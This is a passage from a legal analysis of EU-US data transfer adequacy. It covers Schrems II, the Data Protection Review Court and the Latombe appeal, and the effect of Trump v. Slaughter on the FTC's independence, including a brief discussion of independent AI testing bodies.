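In both paragraphs, the Court relied on what the Commission's decision left out. Schrems did not have to prove that a Secretary of State had interfered with a complaint. This is close to the German ruling that a mere risk of influence is enough, but here the consequence fell on the Commission, which had to identify the guarantees before it recognised the foreign system. Schrems I also requires protection to work in practice, so a foreign system can fail either because its rules are ineffective or because a guarantee is missing, even if there is no record of interference.

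The Court refused to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transitional period. It left standard contractual clauses valid, but companies that use them must check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to honour them. If the law does not, and extra safeguards cannot solve the problem, the company must stop the transfer. If the company does not stop it, the supervisory authority must intervene.

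### Supervision and redress

The Court assessed the Ombudsperson as a source of redress. Supervision is a separate requirement with a different legal basis, but people often confuse the two because both require independence.

The independent authority that Article 8(3) of the Charter requires can investigate without waiting for a complaint, so it can protect people who never learn that someone has misused their data. Article 47 gives anyone whose EU law rights are violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. That person has to bring the case, and the tribunal must be able to order the other side to remedy the violation.

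A country can have independent oversight of surveillance and still offer individuals no remedy. Facebook and the US government argued that American oversight made up for weak remedies, pointing to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and to oversight bodies in the executive and Congress. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe disagreed, noting that the court certified surveillance programmes annually and did not approve individual targets in advance. He did not consider the inspectors general independent, because they sat inside the agencies they inspected. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, and the intelligence committees of Congress might supervise surveillance, but they offered no individual remedy.

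The requirements also differ in how a country can repair a weakness. Saugmandsgaard Øe noted that, under Article 47, a decision by a body that is not independent can be acceptable if a court can later review all the relevant issues. Court review does not make up for a supervisory authority's lack of independence in the same way. Germany lost its case in 2010 even though the directive already allowed appeals to the courts against its authorities' decisions. Appeals can correct those decisions, but they are a poor remedy when an authority quietly never opens an investigation.

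Paragraph 188 of Schrems II, which is about redress, also quotes the GDPR's recital that a foreign country "should ensure effective independent data protection supervision". The Court did not explain how independent the foreign supervisor must be. Nor had it done so in Schrems I, where it found the FTC's remit too narrow without examining its independence. The recital supports Drechsler's case for a separate test of independent supervision, but neither ruling depended on that question.

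Even the standard for redress is open to dispute. In *Key Legal Issues of the EU’s New U.S. Data Protection Adequacy Decision*, Barczentewicz (2023) examines the draft of the next EU-US arrangement, which replaces the Ombudsperson with a new Data Protection Review Court. He argues that opponents of the draft tend to demand virtually identical safeguards, although the Court of Justice requires only essentially equivalent ones. He stresses that, in paragraph 186, the Court of Justice said only that Article 47 "contributes" to the required level of protection. On his reading, a foreign tribunal need not satisfy every ruling the Court of Justice has made about tribunals in member countries.

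That is a reasonable point about details, such as when an agency must notify someone of past surveillance, but it is weaker on independence. In paragraph 194 the CJEU started from the premise that people must be able to bring legal action before an independent and impartial court. Saugmandsgaard Øe, whom Barczentewicz quotes in support of flexibility, also said that the test must preserve certain minimum safeguards. The judgment leaves room to argue about which guarantees make a foreign tribunal independent, but much less room to argue about whether it must be independent.

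### Do EU countries meet the same standard?

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member country. EU law, including the Charter, therefore does not apply when a member country's intelligence service collects data directly. Facebook argued that the EU could not fairly demand more of the United States than of its own members.

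The criticism is strongest under the Court's own rationale. If the transfer rules exist to preserve the protection that data had in Europe, the fair comparison is with what would have happened had the data stayed there. A European intelligence service might have tapped the same message from a cable, and the Charter would not have restrained it. In that case, the person would lose no Charter protection if the data went to a country with similar powers.

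Saugmandsgaard Øe agreed that a foreign country should not have to meet requirements that member countries do not, and proposed two standards for judging American surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government require companies to hand over data. He thought that EU law would cover a similar European law, because such a law regulates companies, so the Charter should be the standard. Executive Order 12333 allows the NSA to collect data directly, for example from undersea cables. He would have judged this collection by the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all EU countries even in national security matters but is in some respects less strict than the Charter.

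Schrems objected that the second yardstick would mean lower protection in national security cases. He is quoted in *CJEU* (2019), the first statement on the Opinion from noyb, the privacy organisation he chairs.

The CJEU did not adopt the Advocate General's split. It held that Article 4(2) concerns only member states and was irrelevant to a transfer between two companies. The GDPR expressly requires the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security law. The standard had to be the GDPR read in the light of the Charter, because the EU has not joined the Convention and national laws cannot determine the meaning of EU law.

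These answers explain why EU law governs the transfer, but not why the foreign country should face a stricter test than a member country that taps cables itself. A defender of the ruling could say that an adequacy decision is an act of the EU, which must respect the Charter whatever its members may do under their own powers. The defender could add that Europeans can challenge their own governments under the Convention, whereas the Irish High Court found that the Fourth Amendment, the main constitutional protection against unlawful surveillance in the United States, does not apply to EU citizens. The first reply is legally sound but does not remove the unequal treatment. The second gives a practical reason for caution about American surveillance, but it supports using the Convention as the standard at least as well as it supports using the Charter.

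The double standard is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. Later in 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court applied the Charter to member countries' own laws requiring companies to retain or hand over communications data. The Court therefore holds laws like Section 702 to the Charter whether they are American or European, and the double standard mainly concerns direct collection by the state. Barczentewicz adds that some EU countries significantly restrict people's access to information about surveillance, but concedes that those countries may be breaking EU law.

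The choice of standard probably made little difference to the assessment of the Ombudsperson. Saugmandsgaard Øe pointed out that the Convention also requires an independent body to authorise secret surveillance or, failing that, thorough judicial review afterwards. He found no sign of either for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, and he doubted that the Ombudsperson, who answered to the Secretary of State, could provide the missing independent control.

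## The US Data Protection Review Court and the Latombe case

President Biden responded to Schrems II with Executive Order 14086, signed on 7 October 2022. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch and needs no vote in Congress. This one limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and required the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, to set up a Data Protection Review Court by regulation. The Commission relied on these changes in its adequacy decision of 10 July 2023, which covers American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Companies certify themselves, as they did under Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

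### How a complaint proceeds

A European who suspects American intelligence agencies of misusing her data complains to her national supervisory authority, which forwards the complaint to Washington. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, handles the first stage. Under the order (published by GovInfo), the Officer investigates, decides whether an agency broke American law, including the order's own limits, and chooses a remedy, such as deleting the data. The Officer must apply the law impartially but give "appropriate deference" to the findings of national security officials.

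Either the complainant or an intelligence agency can then ask the Review Court to review the case. Three judges examine the classified file and any new submissions. They select a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who argues for the complainant's interest but does not act as her lawyer. If the judges disagree with the Officer, they issue their own decision, which the agencies must follow.

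At both stages, the complainant receives the same fixed answer, that the review either found no violation or led to a decision requiring a remedy. The complainant does not learn which unless the file is later declassified.

The Attorney General appoints at least six judges for renewable four-year terms, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). The judges are practising lawyers with experience in privacy and national security law. They may not have worked for the executive branch in the previous two years or hold any other government post during their term. The Attorney General may remove them only for misconduct, malfeasance, breach of security, neglect of duty or incapacity.

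| Fault that the Court of Justice found in the Ombudsperson | Rule for the Review Court | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson and received her reports | The Attorney General appoints the judges but may not interfere with a review | The Attorney General also sits in the president's cabinet |
| The office was part of the State Department | Judges come from outside government | The Justice Department provides the administrative support |
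| No particular guarantees against dismissal | Removal only for the five listed causes | The limit names the Attorney General and not the president |
| No power to bind the intelligence services | Agencies must comply with decisions | The duty comes from an executive order |
| No legal safeguards that complainants could rely on | Complainants can apply for review, and a special advocate argues their interest | They do not learn the result |

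The court's power to issue binding decisions is the clearest improvement. The protection of judges against dismissal is also an improvement, but it has gaps. Judges need a security clearance to sit on a panel, and the removal clause does not cover the loss of that clearance. A government might therefore be able to keep a particular judge off cases without dismissing her.

### Latombe's case and the answer to it

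Philippe Latombe is a member of the French parliament and sits on the board of the French data protection authority. He sued in a personal capacity, as a user of online platforms that send his data to the United States. He went directly to the General Court, the EU court below the Court of Justice, to ask it to annul the adequacy decision, whereas Schrems had gone through a regulator and a national court. Ireland and the United States supported the Commission.

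On 3 September 2025 the General Court of the European Union dismissed the action in *Latombe / Kommission* (2025). It did not decide whether Latombe was entitled to sue, because it found that the case failed on its merits.

Latombe argued that the Review Court was not an independent and impartial tribunal, as Article 47 of the Charter requires. One of his three reasons was that it reviewed the decisions of an Officer who worked for the Director of National Intelligence. The General Court found this irrelevant because the Review Court's judges examine each case in full and can replace the Officer's decision. That seems right, since under Article 47 full review by an independent court can make up for a first decision-maker who is not independent.

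Latombe also objected that the regulation protected the judges only from the Attorney General's "day-to-day" supervision, which might leave room for other kinds. The General Court answered that the executive order separately bars the Attorney General and the agencies from obstructing or improperly influencing the judges.

Latombe's remaining objection was that the Oversight Board, which advises on appointments, belongs to the executive branch. The General Court considered the Board independent by design. The president appoints its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, no more than three may come from one party, and none may hold another federal post. The judges also relied on the Board as a check on the Review Court, because it was to examine every year whether the Officer and the Review Court had received all the information they needed and whether the agencies had obeyed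 their decisions.

The judgment lists no limit on dismissal among the Board's safeguards. In 2020 the Court of Justice counted the same omission against the Ombudsperson. Fixed terms and party balance are weak evidence of independence if the president can dismiss members before their terms end.

The General Court also described the Board's yearly review as a duty and said that the agencies had to carry out its recommendations. The order's wording is weaker, as it "encourages" the Board to conduct the review and requires the agencies to "implement or otherwise address" its recommendations.

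### A court without a statute

Article 47 also requires a tribunal "previously established by law". Latombe argued that the Review Court failed this requirement because the Attorney General had created it by order, without an act of Congress.

The General Court accepted the facts and agreed that the phrase is meant to ensure that the legislature regulates the organisation of courts, rather than leaving it to the executive's discretion. But it held that a judge must look beyond the form of the founding text and ask whether it contains enough guarantees of independence, especially from the executive. Since a foreign country need only offer essentially equivalent protection, an executive regulation with those guarantees can be enough.

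It then relied on American law. The Attorney General created the Review Court by a regulation that delegated to it his own power to decide whether surveillance of Europeans was lawful. Under US Supreme Court case law, the executive must follow such a regulation while it is in force, so neither the agencies nor the government can overturn the Review Court's decisions.

The appeal to essential equivalence is the stronger part of this reasoning, because other countries organise their courts differently and the EU cannot insist on its own forms. But the purpose the General Court attributed to the phrase is a matter of substance. If the aim is to keep courts free of executive control, a court that the executive created and can abolish falls short, however good its rules are.

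### Can a government bind itself?

The best argument for the Review Court is that a rule the executive has imposed on itself still restrains it. An Attorney General who dislikes a ruling that forces the National Security Agency to delete data cannot set it aside, or dismiss the judges for it, without first changing the regulation, which is part of the published federal code. The Commission would see the change and could suspend the adequacy decision.

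That is valuable to a country that depends on a foreign overseer, because it has most reason to fear interference it cannot see. Repeal is also unlikely unless the president wants to end the adequacy decision, according to Nash (2025) in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, because American companies would face higher costs and an uncertain legal position.

No guarantee is permanent. Parliaments can repeal statutes, and Hungary used the transitional provisions of a new constitution to end its data protection supervisor's term early.

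However, the president can repeal the order, and he also directs the agencies that the Review Court supervises. Changing a statute would require Congress. Nash notes that President Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term. The order also allows the Attorney General to cut off Europeans' access to the complaints system more quickly. They can use it only while he designates the EU as qualifying, and he may revoke that designation with immediate effect if he decides that it does not serve the national interest. The Review Court would keep its judges and rules, but Europeans could no longer bring complaints to it.

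The order also lets the president update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk, and he may keep the update secret. That power allows him to change the rules the judges apply, though it does not affect their independence.

Critics also doubt that the written protection would hold. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*, a first reaction to the judgment, objects that Trump removes officials even where a law guarantees their independence, while the review court's independence rests only on an order. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, report that data protection groups have a related complaint that the judgment does not fit with the Court of Justice's rulings on the independence of Polish judges.

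The threat of repeal could also lead the judges into prior compliance, as the Court of Justice feared in the Hungarian case. The effect on the Review Court is probably weaker because its judges are lawyers from outside government, and losing the post would matter less to them than to a full-time regulator or career civil servant. But the Attorney General decides whether to renew their terms, and because their work is secret, any caution would be very hard to detect.

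On balance, the executive order is good evidence that the Review Court was independent when the Commission assessed it, but much weaker evidence about later years. A statute would be stronger evidence about later years, though not conclusive. A country that accepts an executive guarantee therefore needs someone to monitor whether the guarantee still holds, and it needs to be able to withdraw its acceptance quickly if it doesn't.

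### The facts of July 2023

The General Court held in paragraph 22 that the legality of an EU act depends on the facts and law at the time of its adoption, and that later measures cannot affect its validity. It therefore considered only what the Commission knew in July 2023, and not the change of president in January 2025. The Court's press release, which Malta's data protection authority reproduced in IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), likewise states that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption".

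Commentators dispute whether this was correct. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, concludes that the General Court departed from the Court of Justice's rule in Schrems I that later events also count. Nash attributes the difference to the type of case. Latombe brought an action for annulment, in which EU judges traditionally ask whether the institution acted lawfully when it took the decision, while Schrems I reached the Court of Justice through a national court.

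Nash's explanation accounts for the result, but the judgment does not resolve the conflict. In paragraph 22, the judges cited competition cases, where there is usually no reason to revisit a decision later. An adequacy decision is different because it authorises new transfers every day based on a foreign legal system that keeps changing. It would also be odd for the same decision to be valid in one procedure and invalid in another on the same day.

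The choice of date fits a broader pattern of lenient review that several commentators noticed. Fahey (2025), in *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe*, calls the review "light-touch" and the judgment "historical". Allioui also finds the review less demanding than in the Schrems rulings, partly because the judges drew mainly on the European Court of Human Rights, which leaves states more discretion over intelligence work. She also argues that the judgment's French text weakens the standard by using "substantially equivalent", but this is less convincing because, as a reader of her article pointed out, the French version of Schrems I already used that phrase.

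If the General Court is right about the date, an annulment action can test a recognition decision only against the foreign system as it stood when the decision was adopted. EU law gives private parties about two months to bring such an action, so they must sue before the foreign system has had time to change. Review of later changes depends on the Commission's duty to monitor the foreign system, which the General Court stressed, and on complaints to national authorities that eventually reach the Court of Justice, as Schrems's did after several years.

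The Commission has reasons to keep an arrangement it negotiated, as it did with Safe Harbour. A recognition test that has to keep up with events therefore needs a set trigger for repeating it, such as the dismissal of an overseer before the end of a term, and someone other than the recognising body who can demand the repeat. Latombe tried to make that demand himself. According to ARY News' *EU court upholds Europe-US data transfer accord*, he intended to press the Commission to examine whether changes since 2023 justified ending the arrangement.

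### The Oversight Board after January 2025

The most relevant change came in January 2025, seven months before the judgment, when President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Oversight Board. The members went to court, and the case was still open in November 2025, when Nash wrote that the Board lacked a quorum and probably could not open new investigations. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, which ended job protection for Federal Trade Commissioners, has made it harder for any dismissed official to win such a case.

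Sources disagree about whether the Board had regained its quorum. Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), a law firm's note published on the day of the judgment, describes the Board as quorate again, but Nash, writing two months later, says it was not. PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), published between the two on 25 September, fits Nash's account better because it is a staff report with a statement by a single member, Beth Williams.

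That report also shows that the Board had not stopped working. It covers the policies that intelligence agencies adopted to comply with the order. The yearly review of how the Officer and the Review Court handle complaints is a separate task and bears more directly on independence.

The Review Court kept all its legal powers after the removals. Its judges kept their seats, and agencies still had to comply with their decisions. The Attorney General must still consult the Board before appointing new judges, but without its Democratic members the Board can no longer provide the balanced advice on which the General Court relied.

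The greater loss is information about how the system works in practice. Complainants receive the same answer whatever the outcome, and the files are classified, so outsiders cannot tell from the Review Court's decisions whether it ever rules against an agency. The Board had access to the relevant information and was to certify publicly each year whether the system was working. Without a functioning Board, a European assessor can read the rules but has very little evidence of how US authorities apply them.

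### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, in Case C-703/25 P. He wants it to set the judgment aside and annul the adequacy decision itself or, failing that, send the case back to the General Court. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The General Court was wrong to find that the rules on appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges leave their independence intact.
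- It was wrong to treat the contents of the founding text as sufficient and to disregard its form, when Article 47 requires a tribunal established by law.
- It should have required an independent body to authorise bulk collection in advance, and it wrongly set aside earlier European rulings on surveillance.
- It contradicted itself in accepting the president's power to update the purposes of bulk collection in secret.

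The second ground seems strongest because it raises a pure question of law and can draw on the General Court's own account of the purpose of the "established by law" requirement. The first is harder because it partly challenges the assessment of the evidence, which the Court of Justice reviews only within narrow limits on appeal.

Success on either would also affect the third. The General Court held that Schrems II requires only after-the-fact judicial review of bulk collection, and it named the Review Court as the body that provides it. If the Review Court is not a proper tribunal, bulk collection has no judicial control before or after the event, and the finding on surveillance loses its basis too.

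Latombe does not challenge, in any of his four grounds, the General Court's decision to judge the facts as they stood in July 2023, so he could win without the Court of Justice considering the removals from the Oversight Board. The Court of Justice could also dismiss his case without ruling on any of these points, because the General Court left open whether he was entitled to sue, and Nash thinks the Court of Justice may decide that he was not.

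On 19 November 2026 Duball reported that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling, and mentioned no opinion from an Advocate General. According to the same report, Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official responsible for international data flows, told a conference that the Commission would continue to defend the system. Schrems was preparing a separate challenge but had not yet lodged it. Nash expects a new case to reach the Court of Justice through a national data protection authority. The judges could then ask how the Review Court has worked in practice and who is left to check it.

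## The US Federal Trade Commission after Trump v. Slaughter

The Review Court and the Oversight Board deal with American intelligence agencies, while companies that import European data under the Data Privacy Framework answer mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). When the European Commission adopted the framework in 2023, it treated the FTC as independent, partly because the president could dismiss its members only for reasons listed in a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

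### How the framework relies on the FTC

If a company breaks its public promise to follow the framework's principles, the FTC can treat that as deception, as it could under Safe Harbour. The FTC can investigate, issue orders in its own proceedings and sue in federal court. In 2019, for example, it won a $425 million judgment against Equifax, a credit-reporting company, under a rule that protects customers' financial data. The Department of Transportation enforces the framework against airlines.

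Few complaints reach the FTC. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said at the conference Duball covered that a complaint gets there only after the company has failed at every earlier stage. The company must first answer the complaint itself. An independent dispute-resolution body can then try to settle it, and binding arbitration is available. The FTC can also open an investigation without a complaint.

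Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter she wrote as chair of the European Data Protection Board, points to recitals 58 to 60 of the adequacy decision, part of the numbered paragraphs in which the Commission gives its reasons. They refer to the independence of the American authorities and note that the president may remove the FTC's five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Recitals do not create obligations, but the Court of Justice looked for such findings, and found none, when it annulled Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield.

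In 2023, the FTC's formal protections came fairly close to the standard for European authorities. Its members served seven-year terms, longer than the GDPR's minimum of four, and no more than three of the five could belong to one party. Its independence was weaker in other respects. The president could dismiss members for "inefficiency", a looser ground than the GDPR's "serious misconduct", and chose the chair from among them, and the White House could influence the agency through its budget. The European Commission had therefore already accepted something less than complete independence.

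### The dismissals and the ruling

When President Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March the president dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the three faults in the statute.

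Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and only Slaughter's claim went ahead. She won in the trial court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency and the same statute. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC member, without giving any of the statutory reasons. The Court unanimously held that the FTC did "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" work and exercised no executive power, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal. In the following decades, Congress created dozens of other commissions on the same model.

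In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that the FTC enforces and administers about 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. He classed all of this as executive power. The Constitution gives that power to the president, so in Roberts's view the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf.

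The case was about dismissal, and the majority did not directly decide whether the president may also order the FTC to bring or drop a case. In *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the lawyer Max Noll suggests that the majority's reasoning can be read to allow this. Roberts's statement that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" supports Noll's reading. The difference between the two powers matters little for the EU's purposes, because a commissioner who knows she could be dismissed for an unwelcome decision may do what the president wants without an order.

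### Accountability to an elected president

The majority defends presidential control on democratic grounds. According to Roberts, the framers of the Constitution had seen American states run by governors who could act only with a council's consent, and concluded that when power is shared, officials can blame each other and voters cannot tell whom to punish. Voters know whom to blame when there is a single president, but on this view he can fairly answer for his officials only if he can dismiss them.

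Roberts also denied that protected agencies are free of politics. He argued that officials who do not depend on the president often become more dependent on Congress. In his view, Congress had used *Humphrey's Executor* to take power for itself.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, agreed that accountability is valuable but argued that the Constitution also protects other values, such as stability and impartial administration. She thought Congress and the president should balance these values, as they had done for more than a century. She also thought the old arrangement left the president plenty of influence. He could name the chair, shape the budget and remove a member who neglected the job, and the FTC's priorities had shifted between administrations.

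Her most useful point for a foreign government is that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A president can get around the party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term gives a commissioner little security if the president can end it at any time. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members left.

American judges had also noticed what the Court of Justice later called prior compliance. In 1935 the Supreme Court wrote that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Sotomayor quoted this, along with Senator Daniel Webster's 1835 warning that an unlimited power of dismissal would breed "pliant subserviancy". The two courts largely agree about how officials behave when they can lose their jobs at any time, but the majority in *Slaughter* regards their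 responsiveness to the president as the purpose of the system, whereas the Court of Justice regards a regulator's responsiveness to the government as a defect.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the power it gave the president, who now controls the rulemaking and adjudication that Congress assigned to independent agencies. A company that the president dislikes might survive one agency's investigation, Gorsuch wrote, only to face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution under the rules of a third. Sotomayor added that a president can also use such agencies to reward allies. That is probably the greater risk for Europeans, whose data may be held by a company that the White House wants to protect.

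Germany made a similar argument about ministerial control in 2010, and the Court of Justice answered that parliaments, statutes and courts can keep a regulator accountable. But both the German and American arguments concern citizens of the regulator's own country. A customer in Lyon whose data is stored in Virginia cannot vote against the US president, so the accountability Roberts describes does not protect her. She depends on officials who apply the law to a company even when the president would prefer otherwise.

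Presidential control has one advantage for a foreign government, because a president can order the FTC to honour a promise he has made to Brussels. But he can also order it to be lenient with American companies during a trade dispute, and commissioners who refused would risk removal.

### What the ruling leaves open

Roberts wrote that the FTC's work lies in "the heartland of executive power", so the Court did not need to define where that power ends. Pages 27 and 28 of the opinion set out what remains undecided. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part, so it has only five votes, although the three dissenters would protect more bodies than the majority.

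| Kind of body | Position after the ruling |
| --- | --- |
| Agencies that make binding rules, decide cases and sue, such as the FTC | The president may dismiss the members at will |
| The Federal Reserve | Its governors can keep their protection, according to the dissent's account of *Trump v. Cook* |
| Courts that Congress creates outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
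| Bodies with only investigative and informative powers | Undecided, but Congress may create independent agencies to assist it |
| Lower-ranking officials and civil servants | Older precedents still allow protection, and the majority did not discuss them |

Roberts left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because it may belong to the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerned the president's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's governors. Sotomayor cites that decision for the rule that the Federal Reserve's protection against dismissal is lawful, and quotes from it that "the appearance of independence is key to the Federal Reserve's design". The Court of Justice similarly requires data protection authorities to remain above suspicion of partiality. Sotomayor asked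 why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority's answer rests more on history than on any difference in the risk of political interference.

Courts outside the regular judiciary are often called non-Article III courts, after the article of the Constitution that guarantees federal judges their tenure. The government itself told the justices that protecting these courts' judges from removal raised "a different set of questions". Congress might therefore be able to make the Data Protection Review Court more secure if it established the court by statute and protected its judges.

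The last row of the table matters because of the Austrian case, where the regulator's staff answered to the Chancellery. Gorsuch notes that presidents can remove civil service protection by reclassifying posts as policy-making, and that a 2026 measure covers tens of thousands more posts, including some in independent agencies. A foreign assessor therefore needs to check who can dismiss an agency's investigators as well as its members.

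### A body that tests but cannot enforce

The reservation for investigative bodies may matter most for AI. It bears on whether Congress could create a federal body to test AI models and publish the results, with no power to fine developers or block releases, and protect its head from dismissal.

Two passages in the opinion count in favour. Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress to legislate. Earlier, he wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions. A testing body that reported to Congress and had no other powers would fit both descriptions fairly well.

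But neither passage decides such a case, and Roberts added that Congress may not impose these agencies on the president. A testing body inside an executive department, or one whose reports guide what other departments do, would be much harder to describe as an assistant to Congress. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and issues recommendations, among the agencies that the ruling is likely to bring under presidential control. The majority neither confirmed nor rejected that example. If she is right about the Board, a lack of enforcement powers does not protect a body from presidential control.

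At most, the opinion therefore leaves Congress room to try to protect a testing body's leaders from removal. It does not make any existing testing body independent, because the protection would have to come from a statute, which a court might still strike down. The legal case for protection would also weaken with each power that Congress gave the body. If the body could order a developer to withhold a model, it would be doing the sort of work that led FTC members to lose their protection.

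The ruling makes it hard for US federal agencies to pass any recognition test that asks for both independence and enforcement powers, as Article 45(2)(b) of the GDPR does. A federal agency that can compel companies to obey will now usually have members whom the president can dismiss. One that can only investigate might keep its independence but would lack the required enforcement powers. Recognition of test reports does not depend on the testing agency having those powers, because the accepting country can use the results and do the enforcing itself. State agencies could still have both independence and enforcement powers, since the ruling concerns the powers of the federal president.

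### The European response

noyb, Max Schrems's privacy organisation, wrote to the European Commissioner responsible for data protection, Michael McGrath, the next day. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems asked for an orderly repeal of the adequacy decision, with transition periods so that companies would not face a sudden "compliance cliff" like those after the two earlier annulments. He noted that the decision mentions the FTC more than 250 times, and argued that no other American body has a comparably broad power to enforce privacy promises.

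Schrems also described a conflict that will outlast the present administration. The EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection, while the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court now reads it, forbids that independence. To resolve the conflict, one side would have to change its constitutional law.

His letter overstates the ruling in places. He wrote that any independent executive authority in the United States is now unconstitutional, but the majority left some questions open. Those questions do not help the framework much, because a substitute for the FTC would need enforcement powers, and those powers bring an agency under the president's control.

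The European Commission's first reaction was cautious. A spokesperson said it had "taken note" of the ruling and would analyse its implications, according to *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm thought the Commission was unlikely to suspend or repeal its adequacy decision in the current geopolitical climate.

On 9 July the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD, 2026), which brings together consumer and digital rights groups from both sides of the Atlantic, also wrote to the European Commission. The Norwegian and American heads of its steering committee signed the letter. They asked the Commission to revoke the adequacy decision if it found American oversight insufficiently independent, and to prepare a public plan for that event. Later in the letter they treated the answer as settled: "Without an independent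 FTC, the adequacy decision cannot be maintained."

The data protection authorities followed on 31 July with a letter from Talus on behalf of the European Data Protection Board. She called an independent supervisory authority "one of the key elements" of an adequacy assessment. She asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects how the adequacy decision functions, and to keep the Board informed. She did not ask for suspension or claim that the United States no longer offers adequate protection. The letter is mild, given that the Board's members are the authorities whose independence the Court of Justice has defended since 2010.

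It is unclear how the Commission replied. Duball reports that at the November conference, Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" with American officials, but largely shared Greenstein's confidence that the ruling would not affect the framework. She said the ruling concerned the commercial side, not government access to data, and left the other legal routes for transfers untouched. Nearly five months after the ruling, the Commission had not announced a conclusion.

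noyb's lawsuit has also taken longer than planned. In its public statement of 30 June, noyb said that it would sue "in the coming weeks" and that such a case usually takes two to three years. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting the challenge. He had not lodged it by 19 November, and no report of a filing had appeared by early December. Even if he files soon, the adequacy decision could remain in force until 2029 unless the Commission acts or Latombe wins his appeal.

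If he brought a direct action, judges following the General Court's approach in *Latombe* would decide it on the facts of July 2023, when FTC members were still protected from removal. So he would probably have to go through a national court again to rely on *Slaughter*.

Commentators also disagree about companies that use standard contract clauses instead of the framework. Klingvall said the clauses rely on oversight by other institutions. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to reconsider their transfer assessments, because many relied on an independent FTC to police the American recipient. noyb goes further and thinks an honest assessment must now find the transfers unlawful. That conclusion depends heavily on the Oversight Board and the Review Court, which appear in many of these assessments. The FTC's change of status alone seems a weaker reason, because a contract still binds the American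 recipient and a European authority can still order the exporter to stop the transfers.

### Is independence a condition or a factor?

If independence is a condition of adequacy, the European Commission has to show that the FTC is still independent or find a substitute for that independence. If independence is one factor among several, other strengths of the US system might make up for its loss.

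Noll takes the first view. Like Drechsler, he argues from the EU treaties, and concludes that Article 45(2)(b) can only be understood as a "substantive precondition". He thinks the FTC seemed to meet it before the ruling, since its legal position was comparable to a European authority's. In his view, dismissal at will rules out any oversight close to the European standard, even if the president is still not allowed to give the FTC orders.

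The other view starts from the wording of Article 45(2), which only tells the Commission to take independence into account. The law firm CMS's *US Supreme Court ruling puts transatlantic data sharing at risk* describes the FTC's enforcement role as one part of a broader structure of oversight and redress, but accepts that challengers can now argue that a central pillar has gone. Talus's phrase, "one of the key elements", fits either view.

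The Department of Transportation is probably the best evidence for treating independence as a factor rather than a strict condition. The president can remove its head at will, yet the European Commission accepted it in 2023 as the enforcer of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework for airlines. Either the Commission did not regard independence as a strict condition then, or that part of its decision was defective from the start and nobody has successfully challenged it.

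A strength elsewhere in the system can make up for a missing one only if it does the same job. The framework's dispute bodies and arbitrators, like the courts, handle only complaints brought to them. The Safe Harbour ruling called for supervision that can detect violations as well as punish them, and only the FTC does that for most companies in the framework.

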